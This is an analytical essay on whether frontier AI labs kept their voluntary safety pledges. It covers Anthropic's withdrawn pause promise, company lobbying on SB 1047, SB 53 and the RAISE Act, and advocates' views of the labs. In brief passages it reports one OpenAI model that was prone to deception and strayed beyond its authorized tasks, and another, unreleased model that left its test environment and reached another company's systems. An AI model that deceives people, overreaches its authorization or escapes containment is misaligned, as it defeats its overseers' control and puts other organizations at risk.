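PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording. The next two passages come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The April clarification added little, since any company is free to pause.

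Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. Pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in such a race, which may also be the most likely situation.

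Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. The federal government had done little about AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cited a finding by the RAND research institute that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible." It argued that if a careful company paused, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition," according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

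This argument has some merit. A pause by one lab might achieve little if its rivals carried on, and openly withdrawing a promise at least lets people react. Anthropic could instead have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It considered doing so but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

But Anthropic says it knew when it made the promise in 2023 that it probably could not manage some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The Future of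 Life Institute has asked the company to reverse the change.

The timing also matters, because Anthropic made three changes when the existing rule had begun to constrain it or was about to, though each change has a defensible explanation. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to be confident that its models had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It replaced the policy two weeks later. In a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. And after admitting in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

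Karnofsky judged a safety framework by how often the company revises it and whether it settles the open questions. Anthropic revised its framework often, as he recommended, publishing eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. But it did not settle the hardest question, which was how to safeguard its most dangerous future models. In 2023 it left those safeguards largely undefined, planning to fill them in later. In 2026 it replaced that plan with a general request for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

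The policy did have effects while the promise was in force. Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous questions about biology because it had to comply, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Laws in California and New York have since made such frameworks compulsory. Anthropic had also hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes this mostly did not happen.

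The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review the reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of the August 2026 report with access to a private version and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Letting an outsider disagree in public is better than relying on Anthropic's own judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The company had also changed the threshold for automated AI research since its previous report.

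### Promises kept at a cost

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more prone to deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI gave up a major release in a competitive market, although it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

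This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the company would put safety ahead of profit, because business customers also don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team considered dangerous. The decision was also still OpenAI's to make. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had urged the company to stop letting its leaders override its safety advisory group.

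Anthropic has made sacrifices too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply from Amodei to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners so that they could improve their defenses. He thinks this probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He also wrote that the company's filters for biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as less restrictive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that in November Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

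Only some of these sacrifices fulfilled a promise. The filters did, because Anthropic's policy commits it to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. The policy did not clearly require Anthropic to hold back Mythos, and the company held it back in the months after dropping its general promise to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

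Anthropic has also met less demanding goals. It set a deadline of January 2027 to build a system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and deadline and graded the result itself, but the goal was specific and had a date, so the company could have publicly failed to meet it.

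### What a broken promise is evidence of

By withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic greatly reduced the promise's value. The promise was meant to bind the company when stopping would hurt it most, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop in a close race with a careless rival. Outsiders can still hope it would stop, just as it held back Mythos, but they have to trust its leaders to decide well each time. Any legislators who voted against a bill because they were counting on the original promise would have made a mistake, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

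The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about those motives. Suppose an observer in January 2026 had put the probability that Anthropic was sincere at 50%. A sincere company under the same pressure might have had a 60% chance of dropping the promise, and an insincere one a 90% chance. The observer should then lower that estimate to 40%. Suppose also that a sincere company would have had a 50% chance of holding back a valuable model for four months, and an insincere one a 20% chance. Learning that Anthropic did this with Mythos should raise the estimate from 40% to about 63%. The figures are invented, but they show how a promise can lose most of its value while the evidence about the company's sincerity is mixed.

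Pledges of this kind also have a weakness even when they are sincere. A company that promises to pause benefits immediately, through a better reputation and perhaps less pressure for a law. It has to make sacrifices only when a model approaches the threshold, and by then it may have more money at stake and stronger rivals. A leader who was sincere in 2023 could still face an overwhelming case for changing the policy in 2026. Advocates who accept a pledge in place of a law therefore take on a risk that grows as AI becomes more capable.

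Outsiders can check one implication of Anthropic's explanation. If the company dropped the promise because being careful alone would have put it at too great a disadvantage, it should want a law, even a strict one, that makes its rivals equally careful. The same applies to the other labs that now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

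## What the companies did when safety bills came up

Since 2023, legislators have proposed several safety bills that would bind all the large labs. Anthropic asked for cuts to a tougher bill, then backed the milder ones. OpenAI asked Congress for strict rules and then opposed weaker ones in California. Google and Meta resisted the bills, partly through trade groups.

### Altman's licensing proposal

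In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that regulating AI was essential. He proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain capability level and could revoke the license of a developer that broke safety standards. He also recommended independent audits.

The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had already lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which imposes strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, and some officials wanted to include general-purpose AI in that class. In September 2022, OpenAI told them that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's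 lobbying affected the outcome.

A company could consistently want licenses for very capable future models and light rules for GPT-3. Altman's later testimony is harder to reconcile with his first. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to The Washington Post. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that AI companies insisted they were "pro-regulation" in 2023, and that the consensus fell away once power shifted toward opponents of regulation. Altman may also have changed his mind about the downsides of licensing. Either way, a legislator who had relied on his 2023 testimony would have lost his support within two years.

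### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used about ten times as much computing power as any model of the time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described what a developer would have to do under the version it considered that June:

- Before training, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down.
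- Before release, assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.
- Keep the model off the market if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.
- From 2028, get a certificate from an outside auditor.
- Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

For a first violation, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model. The bill was still less strict than what Altman had asked Congress for, because developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. The committee stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and that its risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow.

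Google told legislators that a California AI regulation bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* noted that an official analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and Meta as having "concerns." The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June 2024 letter in which Meta objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist."

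A month before that letter, Meta had signed the Seoul promise to hold back any model that exceeded Meta's own risk thresholds. It is hard to see why the science would be good enough for that promise but too immature for a bill that let developers write their own safety plans. The main difference was that the bill, unlike the promise, would have let a court penalize Meta for violations.

OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the technology affects national security and competition with China, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill."

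OpenAI's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, but the three federal bills it said it supported were far from a licensing regime. As the company described them, one backed the government's new AI Safety Institute, one gave researchers access to computing power and other resources, and one funded AI education. OpenAI also presented its voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal effort already under way. It made these promises sound more like law by mistakenly writing that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said included the commitments. The companies made their commitments three months before Biden issued the order, and nobody outside government signs an executive order.

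### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic told the legislature that it did not support the bill as written but would if Wiener made the changes it listed (Anthropic, 2024). It did not think private companies had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It also thought nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should let companies write their own plans, punish them for lying about the plans, and hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

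Wiener amended the bill in August. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, describes the main changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| What Anthropic wanted | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| No new state agency to oversee frontier models | Wiener removed the agency, but gave some of its powers to an existing one |
| No penalties before a catastrophe, except for missing or false safety plans and imminent danger | Civil penalties would apply only after harm or when there was an imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
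| Courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Wiener agreed |
| No rule requiring uniform prices for AI models and computing power | Wiener removed the rule |
| No identity checks on customers buying large amounts of computing power | The checks stayed |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | The deadline stayed at 72 hours |

On the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It did not ask him to sign. Anthropic had helped weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm approval, as one would expect from a company that wanted a law but sincerely disliked parts of this one. A company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without much risk of being regulated might have done the same, but it would have had little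 reason to tell the governor that the costs were manageable.

The sentence that Yew and Judge quote about not legislating "too prescriptively, too early" also reads differently in the context of the August letter. In the next sentence, Amodei argued that the young science was also a reason to push companies to invest in safety research, which he thought the bill would do. He added that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, between August 2026 and August 2027.

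The amendments did not satisfy the trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, joined a coalition that still objected to what CCIA (2024) called the bill's "untenable liability risks." Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would pre-empt state laws without creating a federal safety law to replace them. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium too.

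The clearest case of a lab offering voluntary measures in exchange for exemption from binding ones is OpenAI's March submission to the White House. OpenAI suggested that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government on security and get relief from state rules in return. Brennan and colleagues summarize its position as proposing that any federal requirements be entirely voluntary.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times and called for a federal law that would make companies disclose how they test and manage dangerous models. He also suggested that such a standard could eventually replace state laws. Brennan and colleagues at the AI Now Institute welcomed his opposition but thought a weak federal law that stopped states from going further would be as dangerous as no law. They compared it to Washington state's facial recognition law. Many advocates wanted to ban police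 use of the technology, but the state, with Microsoft's support, instead passed a law that Brennan and colleagues say prescribed optional audits and consultation.

The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to add a similar measure to a defense bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state legislators could still regulate AI, but with a greater risk of lawsuits.

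### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report became the basis of Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but could decide what was in it.

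Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it, which the committee says they did to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. They also let companies give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used only internally, instead of disclosing those risks publicly.

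Anthropic was the only frontier lab that the committee named as a supporter. In its endorsement, Anthropic said it preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. Two trade groups opposed the bill, and three others, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Some groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes.

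OpenAI was less direct. In August 2025 it sent Newsom a letter about state AI rules in general, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). PYMNTS reported that OpenAI wanted California to presume that a company met the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also wanted the state to take account of companies' agreements with a federal testing center. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

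Signing the European code is more than an ordinary pledge because the code, though voluntary, is meant to help companies comply with a binding law. The federal testing agreements were not tied to such a law. SB 53 included a narrower version of OpenAI's idea, which lets state officials accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict as SB 53. A company's promise or private agreement would not qualify.

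Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version but still wanted federal legislation.

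Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had dropped the same requirement ten months earlier, so the industry's success there only delayed a state audit requirement.

OpenAI has since become more supportive of state regulation. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. Earlier that summer, one of its unreleased models had left its test environment and reached another company's systems. OpenAI (2026) also supported a California bill on children and companion chatbots that August.

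The table compares the companies' public positions with their conduct in the three contests for which the record is clearest.

| | What it had said or promised | SB 1047 (2024) | Moratorium on state laws (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Altman asked for federal licensing | Opposed | Offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance |
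| **Anthropic** | Companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks | Sought cuts, then judged it probably worth the cost | Opposed | Endorsed |
| **Google** | Signed the White House and Seoul commitments | Opposed unless amended | Lobbyists supported it | Trade association sought changes |
| **Meta** | Signed the White House and Seoul commitments | Raised concerns, especially about open-source models | Lobbyists supported it | Trade association sought changes |
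| **Outcome** | | Newsom vetoed it | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Became law after cuts |

Google and Meta are harder to assess than the other two because trade groups often argue on their behalf. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reports that Google did not publicly state its position on a different California bill, but paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence it. Google disclosed spending nearly $700,000 that year on lobbying state leaders about several bills, but the total doesn't show how much it spent on any one bill or which changes it wanted.

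### Did officials accept pledges in place of a law?

The officials who explained their opposition to SB 1047 most fully gave reasons other than the companies' safety pledges. If pledges forestall laws, some officials should have cited them as a reason not to act.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. The message does not mention the companies' promises. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. In a reply, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted his warning that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

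In his veto message, Newsom objected to focusing on the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them and requires even less of smaller developers. Its duties were lighter, so the burden on the industry probably mattered more to him than his message suggests.

Some members of Congress also opposed SB 1047. In a letter for the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too immature and that the bill neglected existing harms such as discrimination. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still found too little evidence for such a restrictive law and thought California should defer to Congress. They did not cite the companies' pledges either. OpenAI did cite them, but it also quoted Lofgren at length, which suggests that it expected her arguments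 about innovation to influence California officials.

Voluntary cooperation may still have helped the opponents indirectly. Among the efforts already under way, Newsom cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which depended partly on voluntary help from the labs. The institute could not compel labs to submit their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed a month before the veto to let it test theirs. In its August letter, Anthropic said it expected the institute's guidance to draw on such collaboration. It's impossible to tell from Newsom's message whether he would have signed the bill if he had not had the institute's work to cite.

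Supporters of regulation used the pledges more openly. The Assembly committee cited the companies' own procedures as evidence that SB 1047 would not be onerous. Wiener argued in hearings that promises were not enough because nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. Anthropic similarly told Newsom that some companies had no safety framework and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs.

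The best examples of officials who preferred pledges come from Washington, where House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments around the time of the White House Accord. But he had already led the House when it passed the moratorium, so he did not need the labs' promises to oppose regulation. Pledges may also have influenced officials who did not say so, and several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies used pledges this way. In the public record, however, California's legislators used the pledges of 2023 and 2024 more to argue for a law than to excuse inaction.

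### Which promises became duties

Senator Scott Wiener's office stated in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The law codifies some of these promises much more than others.

| Voluntary practice | What SB 53 requires | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and comply with it | Its danger thresholds and safeguards |
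| Revising the framework | They must review it every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days | Whether to weaken it |
| Publishing test results with a new model | They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part | Which tests to run and whether to involve outsiders |
| Telling governments about dangers | Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether to report problems that fall short of the law's definition |
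| Letting employees raise concerns | Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, and no frontier developer may punish certain staff for reporting catastrophic dangers | How to respond to the concern |

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A lab that ignored its own framework used to risk only its reputation, but now the attorney general can seek a penalty. The law would still have let Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause, as long as the company published the change and its reasons.

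SB 53 follows most of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Companies write their own safety plans, the state polices their honesty, no new agency sets standards, companies have 15 days to report most incidents, and whistleblower protections exclude contractors. The law omits liability for a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic had also warned Newsom that transparency alone could let companies announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Endorsing SB 53 anyway may have been a sensible compromise after a veto, but the law is incomplete by Anthropic's own standard.

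The pledges became law in a form that the most safety-minded lab could accept, and it already did most of what SB 53 requires. Legislators found it much easier to make companies describe their safety practices than to make them hold back dangerous models. Neither California nor New York wrote into law the Seoul promise not to release a model whose risks were intolerable, and Hochul's changes removed a similar rule from New York's bill.

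### The charge that Anthropic wants to hurt its rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had backed an exemption in SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers.

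The details of SB 53 mostly support Amodei. A smaller developer has few duties unless it trains a model with enormous computing power. If it does, it must protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Anthropic had also tried to protect smaller companies from SB 1047, which is the opposite of what a lab trying to crush start-ups would have done. It wanted officials to be able to raise the bill's threshold over time, and it asked for a high minimum before a company that adapted someone else's model would count as a developer.

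Sacks would have a better case if he meant large rivals, since SB 53 makes them publish what Anthropic already publishes. But Wiener presented this as a benefit because it creates a level playing field. Anthropic would have supported SB 53 whether it was sincere or wanted to raise its rivals' costs, so its support doesn't show which motive it had.

The other market leaders also did not act as though they wanted regulation to protect them from competition. Transformer noted that no big technology company publicly supported SB 1047, which the investor Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator portrayed as a ploy by AI's leaders to keep out competitors. Lofgren and Eshoo were concerned that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their power. SB 53 reduces that risk by giving regulators little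 discretion, but this also makes it harder for them to demand more than companies choose to offer.

### Campaign money

Money from the AI industry went to both sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors light national rules over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally, along with his wife. The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI supported the final version of that law while Brockman was funding a campaign against Bores.

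In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the group. Meta set up its own political committees, and The New York Times reported that month that the company was putting $65 million into state races.

Brockman's donations don't prove what OpenAI intends, because he may disagree with some of his colleagues. Anthropic's $20 million donation is good evidence that it wants some kind of regulation, since that is a lot to spend on a pretense and a company that wanted no rules would have preferred a more hands-off Congress. It is weaker evidence of how strict Anthropic wants those rules to be. A company can also gain influence over a law by helping to elect people who support it.

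After the November elections, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group's record may depend more on which party's candidates it backed than on what voters thought of AI. But a legislator considering a safety bill now has less reason to fear the industry's money than one did in 2025.

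### Counting cases of influence

Letters and votes on a few American bills cover only part of what companies do. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues used earlier research and media reports to list 27 ways companies can bend regulation or public bodies toward their own interests. They then searched for these in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

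They found 249 cases, and neither of the two most common types requires a safety pledge. One is what they call narrative capture, in which companies or their allies portray regulation as unnecessary, excessive or obsolete, often by claiming that it stifles innovation. Google, Meta and OpenAI all argued this way against SB 1047. The other is avoiding existing law, either by violating rules on competition, privacy, copyright and labor or by interpreting them in disputed ways.

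The catalogue shows that attempts at influence are varied and well documented, but it can't show how often they succeed. The researchers chose articles about events where lobbying was likely, and reporters are more likely to write about lobbying that looks effective or scandalous. Labelling something as capture also doesn't prove that it changed a rule. For example, a claim that regulation stifles innovation may persuade nobody, and it may sometimes be true.

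Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined a more complete record of one channel, 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This does not fit the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They also cite earlier work in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so regulators may give more weight to who is commenting than to how much evidence they provide. Public comments also exclude private meetings, where a company can offer a regulator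 a voluntary commitment without anyone else knowing.

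## How advocates and company insiders judge the pledges

AI campaigners mostly agree on what the companies have done but disagree about how to treat them. When a lab has kept some promises, dropped its most demanding one and supported some bills, some campaigners see it as a partner, and others as an unreliable ally, an ordinary business or an opponent.

### Partner, ally, business or opponent

The argument for working inside the labs, or closely with them, is that influence requires access. In forum debates about whether safety researchers should take such jobs, defenders have said that insiders can expose reckless conduct, leave a record of ignored warnings and be in place if the company's internal politics change. They also expect engineers who eat lunch every day with someone worried about the dangers to take those dangers more seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests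 Anthropic's alignment work, has stayed at the company without much optimism. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes a September 2026 post in which he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

Other advocates praise companies' good steps but also demand a law. Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on SB 53, takes this approach, as does Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described former colleagues who want to do right but feel trapped in a race. He called for safety frameworks that meet minimum standards, independent assessments of whether companies meet them, and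 stricter reporting of accidents and near misses. That would keep the safety framework, which the labs invented, but take away their freedom to decide what counts as a good one. Legislators may notice only the praise and overlook the demand for a law. The Walmart experiment is mildly reassuring here, since an endorsement from an environmental group did not reduce support for regulation.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, treats the labs as ordinary profit-seeking firms. An essay on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, makes the same case to the safety community. It argues that frontier models cost so much that only investors expecting large profits will pay for them, so even a lab with better motives must act like a profit-maximizer or lose its funding. When OpenAI's board fired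 Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and the staff, and he was back within days. The essay concludes that advocates should focus less on safety frameworks and unusual corporate structures and regard the labs' policy teams as lobbyists. It also warns against turning the frameworks into law, because legislators would then start from a list of what the companies already like. SB 53 fits that warning, since it leaves the danger thresholds to each company. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state laws is harder to explain by the profit motive, because the moratorium would have freed the company from rules.

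Other groups oppose the labs outright. PauseAI organizes protests and wants an international treaty to halt training of the most powerful models. ControlAI lobbies legislators for a ban on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worked on AI safety for longer than any of the labs has existed, and its leaders called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, no safety framework or promise of care could make it acceptable to build superintelligence. These groups still find the pledges useful, because a written promise gives them something specific to accuse a company of breaking. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

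One objection to outright opposition is that protesters may stop the wrong thing. A forum critic of PauseAI compared it to the anti-nuclear movement, which blocked many power stations while governments kept their bombs. AI protesters might similarly have the most success against the lab that cares most about its reputation. Another commenter replied that the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak, but conceded that the collapse of the Soviet Union probably explains most of the decline.

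Much of the disagreement depends on whether the race can be stopped. In another forum exchange, one participant guessed that Anthropic would have had about a 10% chance of coordinating with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried. Another put the chance at 1% or 2%, partly because an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law. In September 2026 the leaders of rival labs publicly agreed that it was time to slow down. Their agreement was far from a binding limit, but it suggests the lower guess was too pessimistic about whether the companies would cooperate at all. People who accept the lower guess have good reason to want a careful lab to be in the race.

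### Jobs, money and friends

Some critics think this debate comes too late, because the labs have already absorbed much of the safety movement. Their best-documented example is the origin of Anthropic. When researchers left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, prominent people in the movement encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy supporters of AI safety invested.

A post on the effective altruists' forum argues that Anthropic's founders had not earned that trust because they had acted as "moderate accelerationists." It draws on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting about OpenAI, where Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. At a time when developers considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build the larger model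 quickly, delay releasing it, and use the lead to make it safe. Most of the founders also worked on a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, which told competitors what to do next. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years.

The critic admits that the post is not a balanced analysis. Its facts show that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development, but the estimate that they did so by several years depends on what Google and others would have done without them. The facts don't show that the founders were insincere, since they could have believed in the plan and been wrong. Anthropic has long argued that some safety research is only possible on the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier can raise its rivals' standards. One part of the original plan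 eventually worked when Anthropic used several months of its lead in 2026 to work on safeguards for its Mythos models, but by then several companies were in a race that the founders had helped to start.

Advocates may also be co-opted by taking jobs at the companies. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which many effective altruists consult, listed vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work. A critic complained privately that some of these were ordinary engineering or IT support jobs, and that applicants received no warning about the companies' records. The charity removed one listing. According to the essay that treats labs as ordinary firms, technical safety research inside a lab can be valuable because companies want products that work, but the public gains little when advocates join a policy team whose employer profits from weaker rules. Many people in AI safety consider moving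 from a campaign group to a company's lobbying office a sensible career step, though in most industries it would look like changing sides.

Advocates and company insiders have close social ties. Holden Karnofsky, who defended rough early safety frameworks in 2024, co-founded one of the movement's largest funders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes parties on a London rooftop in the early 2020s, attended by the future head of Anthropic's national security testing and a future chief of staff to Dario Amodei, among others. Three of the six members of one British mathematics team went on to work for AI labs. Friends also tend to share a vocabulary. Someone who calls AI development a "race" has partly accepted that stopping alone is pointless, which was Anthropic's main reason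 for dropping its promise to pause.

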